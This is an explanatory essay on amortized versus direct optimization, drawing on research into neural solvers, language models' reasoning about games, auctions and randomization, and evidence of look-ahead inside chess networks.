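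A model that solves a problem on its first attempt may still have searched for the solution. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem on which the mathematician Timothy Gowers had already spent considerable time. A single attempt may include hours of written reasoning in which the model tries and rejects ideas. According to thezvi, much of the effort in the published reasoning goes into checking.

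Training can also reduce the amount of search a model needs. When a group of mathematicians released research problems called First Proof, OpenAI tried them on a model still in training. It solved two at first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training continued. Staff sometimes suggested strategies for it to retry, so training does not entirely explain the later successes.

Some apparent discoveries are rediscoveries of existing results. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. In some cases, somebody had only rediscovered a solution from years earlier. A system that can search the literature may therefore "solve" an open problem by finding an old paper, which is useful but requires no new proof.

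Recombining known ideas is harder to identify. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method for the full Navier–Stokes problem. Scientific American reports that the two methods were similar. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was public, but it cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If the method came from the pair, the agents had a valuable hint. Otherwise, two groups with similar background knowledge arrived at similar approaches independently, and an expert might have been able to predict the approach, though not the finished proof.

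OpenAI has published the internal reasoning for only ten of the 372 problems it solved in October. For the rest, outsiders can read the proofs but not count the failed approaches, so they can't directly measure how much the model searched.

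## Can a network learn the answers instead of computing them?

The seller who guessed a price of 6 from two notebook entries was using amortized optimization in a very simple form. In general, a family of problems has an objective f(x; θ), where x is the choice and θ (theta) is whatever differs from one problem to the next, such as a product's unit cost. The solution is

x*(θ) = argmin f(x; θ),

meaning the x that makes f smallest. (Maximizing profit is the same as minimizing its negative.) An ordinary solver computes x*(θ) afresh for every θ, while an amortized one estimates it with a learned function, usually a neural network that runs once per problem.

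Predicting solutions with a network can be much faster than computing them from scratch. In one case Amos describes, a network took 0.4 milliseconds to predict solutions to a batch of 1,024 problems, while computing solutions of the same quality took 8 seconds.

Developers can train such a network on solved examples, penalizing it for the distance between its answer and the recorded one, or they can skip the examples and score its answers directly with f. The two methods are equivalent for the seller, because a price that is off by e always loses exactly e² of profit. But a network that learns to predict sales records can only learn from examples, since the records contain the prices sellers charged but not what other prices would have earned.

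### Direct and amortized optimizers

Beren Millidge brought this idea into AI alignment in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer responds to each new situation by evaluating options, as a chess program does when it examines possible continuations before moving. An amortized optimizer applies a mapping it learned from earlier solutions. Many systems combine the two, for example by starting a search from a learned guess.

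With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the true optimum, even if nobody has found it before, while an amortized one only becomes a more accurate model of the solutions in its data. Millidge's example is asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves the alignment problem. A perfect model of today's internet would produce what people today write when they speculate about such a book. Similarly, if every seller in the records charged 10% too much, a network trained on those records would too. Its price would be an accurate forecast of what sellers charge, but a direct optimizer would choose a lower one.

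Millidge expects amortized systems to be safer, because their behavior should stay close to their data. But for some problems, the best way to predict the solution may be to compute it, so training could produce a direct optimizer within an amortized one. Millidge considers this possible but thinks powerful search would be hard to fit into a forward pass, which has a fixed length and no loops. One commenter objected that nobody really knows what a direct optimizer requires, and that feed-forward networks are varied enough that some may contain one.

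Some networks could solve small problems by exhaustive search. A network could calculate the seller's profit at all 1,001 prices in parallel and find the best in ten rounds of pairwise comparison, which would take a modest number of layers. But it couldn't check the 10^30 combinations of prices for ten products, because that would take about 10^30 parallel units. It also couldn't make more successive improvements in one forward pass than it has layers. A language model can get around this second limit by writing out intermediate steps, since each forward pass can use what earlier passes wrote.

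Another commenter argued that language models imitate goal-directed people so well that the models probably do something close to search. The reply was that learned rules of thumb could produce the same behavior. Outputs alone can't show which explanation is right, and even someone who could see the mechanism would need a definition of "inner optimizer" to decide whether it was one.

### How many stored answers replace a step of search?

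A semi-amortized method starts from a recalled answer and then improves it. *Memory–Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization* (Pan, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a system that solves some problems in advance and stores the answers. Given a new problem, the system retrieves the solution of the stored problem with the nearest θ and takes K steps of gradient descent, each of which moves x a little in the direction that lowers f fastest. The paper calculates how many stored solutions the system needs to guarantee an error of at most ε on every problem in the family.

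The simplest case is a strongly convex objective, which is shaped like a bowl with at least some minimum curvature everywhere. Each step then multiplies the remaining error by at most ρ, a number below 1. If θ contains d quantities that vary, the memory needed is at most of order

(ρ^K/ε)^d.

K steps shrink the starting error by a factor of ρ^K, so the nearest stored problem can be about ε/ρ^K away. Covering a d-dimensional space at that spacing takes a number of points that grows as the d-th power. Ignoring constants, the bound for ρ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01 is:

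| Refinement steps (K) | Stored solutions, d = 2 | Stored solutions, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10^20 |
| 3 | about 160 | about 9 × 10^10 |
| 5 | about 10 | about 90,000 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |

Each extra step of gradient descent halves the error, so the stored problems can be twice as far apart. That cuts the memory needed by a factor of 4 when two quantities vary and by a factor of 1,024 when ten do. After seven steps, gradient descent reaches the target from any starting point, so stored answers are no longer needed.

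These figures are upper limits. Pan and colleagues also proved that some problems of this kind need at least about (ρ^K/√ε)^d stored solutions. With no refinement, this bound is 100 for d = 2 and 10^10 for d = 10, so pure recall can require a lot of storage when ten quantities vary. The bound does not depend on the number of components in the answer. A solution with thousands of components can be easy to recall if only two quantities vary between problems.

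Memory is more useful when the solver is slow. Gradient descent slows down if the objective is nearly flat around its minimum. In experiments on regression problems with six varying quantities, Pan and colleagues found that extra memory barely reduced the number of steps for a bowl-shaped objective but reduced it substantially for flatter ones.

The bounds apply only to a memory that returns the nearest stored solution. Suppose the seller's unit costs range from 0 to 10, and a profit within 0.01 of the best is good enough. The price can then be off by 0.1, so the nearest stored cost can be 0.2 away, and 25 stored solutions cover the range. But a straight line through two of them gives the exact price for every cost. Pan and colleagues leave open how far neural networks can reduce the memory needed by finding such patterns.

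### When the answer changes abruptly

Patterns are harder to learn where a small change in θ changes the solution a lot. *Expressive Power of Implicit Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 1/x, which is the y that minimizes xy²/2 − y when x is positive. Increasing x from 0.01 to 0.02 changes the answer from 100 to 50. A network that answers in one pass typically has to be larger to stay accurate for x closer to zero.

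The alternative is to repeat a simple update, y ← y − η(xy − 1), which is gradient descent on that objective with step size η. With η = 0.5 and starting from y = 0, it comes within 1% of the answer in 7 steps when x = 1 and in about 920 when x = 0.01. The same small rule works for both, so the harder input requires more steps instead of a larger network. Liu and colleagues proved that well-behaved updates of this kind can represent any map whose steepness is limited around each point, even if there is no overall limit on its steepness.

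Equilibria of games can be harder to learn, because a small change in a game can make its equilibrium jump. In an early test of this approach, *Is Nash Equilibrium Approximator Learnable?*, Duan, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict equilibria for several types of game in which two players had 300 options each. They scored each proposed pair of strategies by the most that either player could gain by switching, so they didn't have to solve the games first. In one type, the traveler's dilemma, this gain averaged 0.26 for random strategies and about 0.000001 for the network's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network processed the 200 test games in under half a second. Standard algorithms took from 4 seconds to nearly 3 minutes to match its accuracy, and one of them sometimes failed to.

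This doesn't conflict with the PPAD-completeness of finding equilibria, because the test games came from the same generators as the training games and had a lot in common with them.

Duan and colleagues also give an example of a jump. Player 2 has one option that is better whatever player 1 does, so the equilibrium depends only on player 1's choice. Player 1 gets 0.5 from choosing left and 0.499 from choosing right, so in the only equilibrium player 1 chooses left. If right gave player 1 0.501 instead, the only equilibrium would have player 1 choosing right, and player 2's payoff would double from 0.5 to 1.

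A network whose output varies smoothly with the payoffs must pass through mixtures of left and right as the better choice changes from one to the other. Suppose it gives each a probability of one half when right pays 0.499. Player 1 could gain only 0.0005 by switching to left, so this is an excellent approximate equilibrium, but it is a poor forecast of what a perfectly rational player 1 will do. Duan and colleagues proved that networks can learn good approximations from enough sample games, but they leave open whether a model of limited complexity could reach zero error.

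Games with several equilibria cause a different problem. Suppose two players earn nothing unless they coordinate on one of two outcomes. The first outcome pays 1 to player A and 0.5 to player B, and the second reverses these payoffs. If each outcome appears in half the training examples, a network that minimizes squared error will predict that both players choose between their two actions with equal probability. Each player then expects 0.375 but could expect 0.5 by always choosing the action for their preferred outcome, so the average of the two equilibria is not an equilibrium. A predictor that assigns probabilities to whole outcomes avoids this by giving 50% to each equilibrium.

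Building symmetry into a network can also rule out some equilibria. *Are Equivariant Equilibrium Approximators Beneficial?* (Duan, Ma and Deng, 2023) studies networks whose answers don't depend on the order in which the options appear, and proves that this symmetry helps them generalize to new games. But suppose two players can each pick one of two options, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Such a network can't distinguish the options, so it can only have both players choose at random. They then average 0.5 each, although matching on either option would give them 1.

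### A Sudoku solver that rarely needed to search

A system can have search built in and make little use of it. *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* (Komissarov, 2026) studies a Sudoku solver that keeps a list of possible digits for each cell. A network deletes digits from the lists. If some cells remain undecided, the solver guesses a digit for one of them and continues, backtracking when it reaches a contradiction. An exact checker rejects any wrong grid, so the solver gives either a correct answer or none.

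The network's first pass settled every blank cell on 6 × 6 puzzles and, in the version that worked well, 94–96% of them on 9 × 9 puzzles. Komissarov points out that the training encourages this, because when a puzzle has only one solution, the ideal first pass deletes every digit that isn't in that solution.

Komissarov then tried 180 harder 6 × 6 puzzles with fewer clues. The solver got 137 right, and six search methods all solved the same 137. In each of the 43 failures, the first pass had deleted a digit that the solution needed, which never happened in the successes. Backtracking could not restore the digit because it only undid later guesses, but it did save work by cutting the number of wrong grids the solver produced from 74,864 to 50.

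Better recall fixed the failures. Swapping digits throughout a Sudoku, such as all the 1s with all the 7s, gives an equivalent puzzle. When Komissarov ran the network on eight relabeled copies of each puzzle and kept every digit that survived in any of them, the solver solved all 180. Relabeling the training puzzles similarly raised the 9 × 9 solver's accuracy from below 1% to 96.5%.

Search did help a little in graph coloring, where the task was to give each of 40 points one of three colors so that linked points differed. The solver started with no colors filled in. Swapping two colors in a valid coloring leaves it valid, so at the start every color was possible at every point and the solver had nothing to delete. On the sparsest graphs, the first pass settled only 1.4% of the points, and backtracking solved 2.9 percentage points more of the graphs than restarting from scratch, averaged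 over three training runs. On slightly denser graphs, the solver failed every time, while an ordinary backtracking program needed about a millisecond.

### Where more steps help

*Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) compared two networks on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of difficult 9 × 9 puzzles. A feed-forward network with 42 blocks of layers solved 93.8% of its training puzzles but only 2.6% of new ones. A network with two blocks that ran 21 times in a loop solved 32.6% of new puzzles, using the same number of layer evaluations and about a twentieth of the weights. Reusing the same layers seems to have forced the network to learn a step that worked generally, instead of memorizing solutions.

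Their full system repeats its update until its internal state nearly stops changing. (This is the "equilibrium" of the title, and has nothing to do with games.) Training used at most 16 iterations, but the system continued to improve beyond that:

| Iterations | Random starts | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 86.4% |
| 64 | 1 | 93.0% |
| 64 | 128 | 99.8% |

When run from several starting points, the system used the answer from the run that had settled most completely, and never checked an answer against the rules of Sudoku. Most puzzles needed far fewer iterations than the hardest ones. On an easier-to-run version of the test, a model that could stop early averaged 59 of a possible 1,024 iterations, and its accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 95.3%.

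The two Sudoku results are compatible. Komissarov generated a separate set of puzzles and warns against comparing scores with Sudoku-Extreme. The network in Komissarov's solver is also recurrent, so even a single pass applies the same layers several times. The solver mostly didn't use its explicit guessing and backtracking, and Huang and colleagues didn't include any.

One-shot prediction also did badly in a comparison on medical images. In *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling*, Häusner, Rudzusika and colleagues (2026) trained networks to reconstruct images from low-dose CT scans. The objective combined how well an image fitted the scan with how plausible the image was, and lower scores were better.

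| Method | Steps | Time | Average objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prediction | 1 | 0.35 s | 45.5 |
| Iterative, all steps trained together | 10 | 0.51 s | 24.4 |
| Iterative, each step trained separately | 10 | 0.53 s | 25.8 |
| The same, then fine-tuned together | 10 | 0.54 s | 23.8 |

The one-shot network saved less than 0.2 seconds, but its score was almost twice as high. The iterative networks' advantage may come partly from receiving the slope of the objective at each step, as well as from running repeatedly. The test images all came from one patient, so the gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

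Learned steps can also stop helping. Häusner and colleagues tested their method on a second problem, filling in missing entries in a table of numbers. They trained it for eight steps, and it beat conventional solvers over those steps. When they kept reusing the last networks, progress stalled after about 14 steps. Two conventional solvers kept improving and overtook it at steps 20 and 29.

Training can teach a network to produce, on its first try, something close to the answer it would otherwise reach by iterating. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes language models that propose an answer and then refine it until it stops changing. During training, their first proposals moved close to the answers that refinement would have reached. The trained models needed only the minimum number of iterations, while a comparison model that also worked in a loop kept improving until about the eighth.

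## How do language models predict the outcome of games and auctions?

The networks in the last section trained on many examples of one kind of problem. A general-purpose language model facing a new game has only the rules and whatever it learned from text about other games. It might recall a similar game, apply a formula or simulate the game. Because it can write before it answers, we can sometimes read part of how it reached the answer.

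### Judging a game before anyone plays it

In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the rules of 121 two-player board games, most of them new variants of tic-tac-toe. The models estimated how likely a draw was, and how likely the first player was to win if there was no draw, assuming reasonable play. These two estimates give the first player's expected payoff, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

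For 78 of the games, the researchers could estimate the payoff under the best possible play. They used mathematics where they could, and otherwise ran a tree-search program 50 times and kept the result if it never varied. The table gives R², the share of the variation in these payoffs that each set of forecasts accounts for:

| Source of the forecast | R² |
|---|---|
| Three language models answering directly | 0.19–0.35 |
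| The same models, writing out their reasoning first | 0.30–0.40 |
| Simulated games between players who move at random | 0.39 |
| People who had never played the games | 0.62 |
| GPT-5, a model trained to reason at length | 0.82 |
| Tree search | 0.89 |

The direct answers were worse than the average result of random play. Five other reasoning models scored between 0.43 and 0.71.

One of the games shows why extra reasoning can help. Three in a row wins on a 5 × 5 board, but the first player can win only on a diagonal, while the second can win in any direction. The rules seem to favor the second player, and GPT-5's average forecast at low effort was −0.63. It rose to −0.21 at medium effort and to 1.00 at high effort, which is the correct value because the first player can force a win. The first player takes the center, then a neighboring cell on a diagonal that the second player has left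 empty. The first player can now complete the line at either end, and the second player can block only one. People, who averaged 0.12, mostly missed this strategy, although it takes the first player only three moves.

Other games have a short solution that doesn't require playing them out. Suppose three in a row wins on a board with 2 rows and 10 columns. The second player can pair the first cell in each row with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. Whenever the first player takes a cell, the second player takes its partner. Every winning line contains a complete pair, so the first player can never win. DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, also predicted a draw, but it didn't find this argument. It compared the game with tic-tac-toe, played out a few moves and concluded that blocking would always work.

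Collins and colleagues had another model, o3, check which methods appeared in the written reasoning of three models. Some responses used more than one:

| Method | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing out moves | 15% | 35% | 44% |
| Comparing with other games | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Calculating | 45% | 38% | 47% |

The comparisons were not always reliable. In one response, DeepSeek R1 described first-player wins as common in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, but later called it a proven draw. The percentages are also approximate, since o3 classified each response only once and the researchers checked only a few by hand. They caution that a model may use methods it doesn't write down, or write down work that doesn't affect its answer. The table leaves out GPT-5, the best forecaster.

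People seem to rely more on simulation. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, asked 238 people to judge the same 121 games and compared their answers with those of several computer models. The best match was a program that simulated about six games in which each player looked one move ahead. Its R² with people's average judgments was 0.81, about as high as the noise in those judgments allows. A program that searched roughly five moves ahead had an R² of 0.65. This is good evidence that people's judgments resemble the results of shallow simulation, but it can't prove that people imagine the games.

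Predicting the best play and predicting people's judgments turned out to be different skills. GPT-5's predictions were closer than o3's to the game-theoretic payoffs but further from people's answers. When the instructions changed from "reasonable" to "optimal" play, GPT-5's fit to the game-theoretic payoffs hardly changed, while o3's improved to about the same level.

### Solving a game by making the players indifferent

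Simple games of a different kind have an exact solution that fits on a few lines. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Suppose Row picks Top or Bottom, Column picks Left or Right at the same time, and Column pays Row this amount:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | 2 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If Row always plays Top, Column will play Right; Row then prefers Bottom, Column switches to Left, and Row goes back to Top. In equilibrium both players must randomize, which a player will do only if both options have the same expected payoff. So each player's probabilities must make the other indifferent.

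If Column plays Left with probability q, Row averages 4q from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom. These are equal when q = 2/5. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column pays 4p + (1 − p) on average after Left and 2(1 − p) after Right, and these are equal when p = 1/5. Row then averages 1.6. The same steps give a closed form for any 2 × 2 zero-sum game without a stable pair of fixed choices. With payoffs a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row,

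p = (d − c)/(a − b − c + d) and q = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d).

In larger games, players may leave some options unused, and the indifference condition applies only to the options they use. With five options each, there are 31 possible sets of used options per player and 961 combinations for the two players. Linear programming finds an equilibrium without checking every combination, but it takes much more arithmetic than the 2 × 2 formula.

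Exploitability measures how far a proposed pair of strategies is from equilibrium. In a zero-sum game it is the total that the two players could gain if each switched to the best reply to the other's current strategy. If A is the table of payoffs, and the vectors **p** and **q** give the two players' probabilities, it equals

max_i (A**q**)_i − min_j (**p**ᵀA)_j,

or the most Row could get against **q** minus the least Column could pay against **p**. It is zero only at an equilibrium. If both players in the example choose each option half the time, Row could average 2 by always playing Top, and Column could cut the payment to 1 by always playing Right, so the exploitability is 1.

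Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, used exploitability to grade a model with 9 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-9B. The model did perfectly on famous textbook games. The researchers then gave it random zero-sum games with no names or stories, and asked for both players' probabilities. They divided exploitability by twice the range of payoffs and counted a game as solved if the best of four attempts scored below 0.10. (The even split in the example scores 0.125, so it would narrowly fail.)

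| Method | 2 × 2 | 3 × 3 | 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| After training on solved 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 games | 100% | 97% | 61% |
| Each player picks the option with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |

The original model did much worse than the simple rule in the last row, which never randomizes. That rule does well on 2 × 2 games partly because about two-thirds of randomly generated ones have an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes.

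Nie and colleagues conclude that the original model had recalled the answers to the famous games. This is plausible, but the random games were also harder to answer. The model had to give numerical probabilities in a strict format, with no room to write out its work, while a question about a famous game often asks only for an action. Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered success on 2 × 2 games from 34% to 10%. Training worked much better, and the model also improved on game sizes it had not trained on. On its first attempt, the trained model solved 33% of the 5 × 5 games, while the original solved none.

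### Stronger models on new games

Larger models that can reason before answering do far better on unfamiliar games. For *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that invents card games with betting and hidden information, similar to small versions of poker. They solved 27 of the games exactly, but the hardest were too large to solve. They then had ten language models play against the equilibrium strategies. The five frontier models roughly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. In 99.1% of the decisions the researchers could score, GPT-6 Astra chose a move that didn't reduce its expected winnings against the equilibrium strategy.

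Breaking even against an equilibrium player is easier than playing the equilibrium. In the 2 × 2 example, if Column plays Left 2/5 of the time, Row averages 1.6 from either option. A Row player who always picks Top therefore breaks even, but a Column player who noticed could switch to Right and leave Row with nothing. The frontier models had a milder form of this weakness because they usually didn't randomize as the equilibrium does, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer in the same situation. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting this, if the models' other moves matched the equilibrium.

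One of the new games used a deck of three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and both players knew who held the queen. The other player could bet. In their written reasoning, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both calculated that in equilibrium this player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack 9/13 of the time, which makes the holder of the queen indifferent between calling and folding. They could hardly have memorized that number, since the program had generated the game.

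It was a poor forecast of how the actual opponents played, however. A player who bet almost always had the king, so GPT-5.4 did well by folding the queen. Astra bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, which called every time, so Astra lost six chips on each bluff. Astra ranked first in the tournament overall but finished 0.95 chips per game below the average in this game.

Lack of access to the opponent's strategy seems to have been a bigger obstacle for the models than calculating a reply to it. In another test, language models wrote complete strategies as computer programs, and other models played against them. In five games where the best possible reply could be calculated, researchers scored play from 0 for the worst reply to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 without access to the opponent's program and 1.02 with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 0.71 to 1.01. Scores above 1 reflect luck in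 the deals.

Auctions show a similar gap between equilibrium play and human behavior. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares five models' bids in several kinds of auction with those of people in earlier experiments. It measures error as the average distance between actual and equilibrium bids, as a percentage of the average equilibrium bid. By the paper's reconstruction, people's error is about 25% in first-price auctions and 6% in second-price auctions, where the equilibrium strategy is simply to bid their true value.

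GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model of the five, bid almost exactly at equilibrium when bidders had private values. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash made larger errors and, like people, found first-price auctions harder than second-price ones. But people tend to bid above their value in second-price auctions, while GPT-4o and Gemini mostly bid below it. An auctioneer could use these three models to guess which format will confuse bidders more, but not how much people will bid. GPT-5-mini's bids would predict the theoretical equilibrium better than they would predict people's mistakes.

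### Working out the odds, then picking one side

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, looked more closely at why models fail to randomize. In the game, Row wants to match Column's choice and Column wants to avoid a match. Leaving out the dollar amounts, the payoffs to Row and Column are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If Column plays Left with probability q, Row is indifferent when kq + (1 − q) = q + 2(1 − q), so q = 1/k. Column's payoffs don't depend on k, so Row should play Top half the time whatever k is. A bigger prize for Row therefore changes how Column plays in equilibrium but not how Row plays. But in an experiment that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published in 2001, 96% of people in Row's position chose Top when k was 8.

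Six current models did the same, choosing Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies when k = 8 and they reasoned first. Yet they had worked out the equilibrium in many of these replies. Foster read a sample in full, and in all 28 replies from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model calculated the equilibrium correctly, then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 compared equilibrium play to flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

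The models had the same trouble when there was no opponent. Foster told them to choose one letter with a given probability and another letter otherwise. When the stated probability was 1/3, Gemma 4 never chose the first letter after reasoning. When it could see its earlier choices, it matched the stated proportion too closely, picking the letter exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences, while independent random choices would do that in about 12. All six models came close to the stated probabilities when they had access to a random-number generator.

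The generator helped less in the game, because some models didn't use it. Claude Haiku 5.5 used it in nearly every decision, and its average error fell from 17 percentage points to 2. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions when k was 4 or 8, and its error did not improve.

Foster asked the models to make a choice rather than forecast one, so their failure to randomize doesn't show that they can't predict. Forecasting equilibrium play with k = 4 only requires giving Left a probability of 1/4, and many of the models wrote down exactly that.

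In Foster's sample, when Gemini 3.8 Flash played as Row, it usually expected Column to play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it expected Row to go for the large prize, so it played Right. These expectations conflict, because Row does better with Bottom against a Column player who always picks Right. The replies look like a simulation of the other player's reasoning that stops after one or two steps, well before the choices settle into an equilibrium.

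### Telling recall from calculation

The clearest evidence of recall comes from changing a game's wording while keeping its payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player always does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round when they had to answer directly, even though the prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. Removing the game's name or rescaling the payoffs made no difference, but replacing the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels ended the constant cooperation. In a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, adjusting a single component of its internal activity could shift the choice from defection to cooperation.

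In this case the models' learned associations led them away from the equilibrium, whereas Qwen3.5 apparently reached it in famous games by remembering them. On 48 random games with neutral labels, the four models came close to an equilibrium in 42%, 17%, 8% and 0% of games. These figures may overstate how well the models did, because the measure considers only how often players use each action. Someone who alternates between heads and tails in matching pennies gets a perfect score, even though their next move is completely predictable.

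Recall also appears in Foster's experiment. When k was 4, 42% of Gemini's replies as Row mentioned Goeree or Holt, so the model had recognized the disguised game as a published one. This doesn't show that recall produced its choice, since other models made the same choice without mentioning the study.

Nie and colleagues found good evidence that the trained version of Qwen3.5 wasn't simply recalling answers. They took 3 × 3 games and added nine bad options for each player, chosen so that the equilibrium stayed the same. The model solved 95% of these 12 × 12 games, compared with 1% of ordinary 12 × 12 games. When the added options were random instead of bad, it solved 6%. It had evidently learned to ignore options that weren't worth playing. Its answers were also about as good after the researchers reordered the options or rescaled the payoffs. Still, these tests can't show whether the model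 uses an internal formula, a few steps of search, or an approximation learned from many solved games.

Written reasoning is more informative. The models derived the bluffing rate of 9/13 and the probability 1/k from indifference calculations that readers can check, so in those cases they did use something like a formula. In the board games, a minority of responses spelled out moves, which is some evidence of simulation. More reasoning effort also changed GPT-5's forecast for the diagonal game, but not its forecast of 1.00 for a game where two in a row wins on a 10 × 10 board. The change could come from simulating more moves or from doing more calculation.

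A model's score alone usually doesn't show which of these methods it used. GPT-5-mini could bid v(n − 1)/n by remembering the formula, deriving it, or comparing the expected gains from several bids. Auctions between bidders whose values follow different distributions would be a better test, because most such auctions have no known formula to remember.

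## What goes on inside networks that choose strong moves?

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model that learned a game on a 3 × 3 board through reward and wrote out multi-step plans for its moves. On a board with one O and six empty squares, the model wrote that there were two Os and one empty square but still chose an optimal move. This makes it very unlikely that the written plan was the reason for the move.

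Researchers study how a network actually chooses moves by examining its activations, the numbers it computes internally for a given input. Board games suit this work because each move has a definite place on the board and a conventional program can work out which moves are good.

### Strong chess without a built-in search

In 2019, the best chess programs combined neural networks with a hand-coded tree search. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that if a plain network trained by reward could play well without that search, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally, assuming reasonable limits on computing power. They reasoned that chess positions are too varied for training to prepare a network for each one, while a search can work out the best move in whatever position comes up.

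In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess by predicting the results of a search. They took positions from 10 million online games and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move, estimating the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the estimates.

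To play, a program ran the network once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and chose the move with the highest prediction. This was technically a search, but only over the current move, since the program never examined the opponent's replies.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids that label, because online ratings are well above those from face-to-face play and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. Against other programs, the largest network's rating was only 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. With that gap, the network would score only about 10% of the points against Stockfish.

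Memorization can't explain how well the network played. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of them started from a position in the training data. But it hadn't learned everything that search provides. Ruoss and colleagues also tested a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. Its rating was 2292 when it chose moves directly and 2858 when it guided a tree search with 400 simulations.

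The network also had trouble finishing games. The training data scored every forced win as 100%, so the network couldn't distinguish checkmate in three moves from checkmate in five. Because it had no record of its earlier moves, it could also keep switching between winning plans without completing one. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

### Which networks are predictors?

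Only some of the networks that researchers have studied learned by predicting an optimizer's choices:

| Network | What it learned from | Where the positions came from |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | Stockfish's estimate for each move | Games between people |
| Leela's policy network | How often a tree search explored each move | Leela's games against itself |
| A Sokoban network | Reward for solving puzzles | Its own attempts |

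Leela's policy network, which suggests moves, is the best test so far of whether learning to predict an optimizer produces internal search. It learned to predict which moves a tree search would favor, and researchers have studied its internals. An earlier Leela network guided that search, so the policy network was in effect learning to match what its predecessor could do with more computation. A separate output, the value head, learned to predict who would win.

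### Finding a future move inside Leela

In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether the policy network of the chess engine Leela represents such follow-ups when it chooses the first move. The study uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not, to exclude positions where simple rules of thumb were enough.

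The researchers' main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle, then on a slightly altered board, for example one with a piece removed, so that the original solution no longer worked. They then reran the original puzzle but replaced a few of its activations with those from the altered board. If the network became much less confident in the correct move, its choice depended on information in the replaced activations.

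Leela has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch one square at a time. In layer 10 of 15, patching the square where the follow-up would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the first move's own square unsurprisingly matter too. Among the other 61 squares, patching the most influential one in each puzzle reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, which would cut 50% to 37%.

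Transformers pass information between positions, here squares, through connections called attention. Jenner and colleagues found a connection that often carried information from the follow-up's square back to the first move's square. When they set only this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 cuts a probability of 50% to 18%. Other parts of the network trace the moves of one type of piece, such as a knight. Blocking the parts that trace the consequences of the follow-up lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles.

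The researchers also used probes, which are small models trained to read a fact from a network's activations. Given the first move, a probe could predict with 92% accuracy where the follow-up move would land. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself. Probing shows that information is present but not that the network uses it, so the patching results are stronger evidence.

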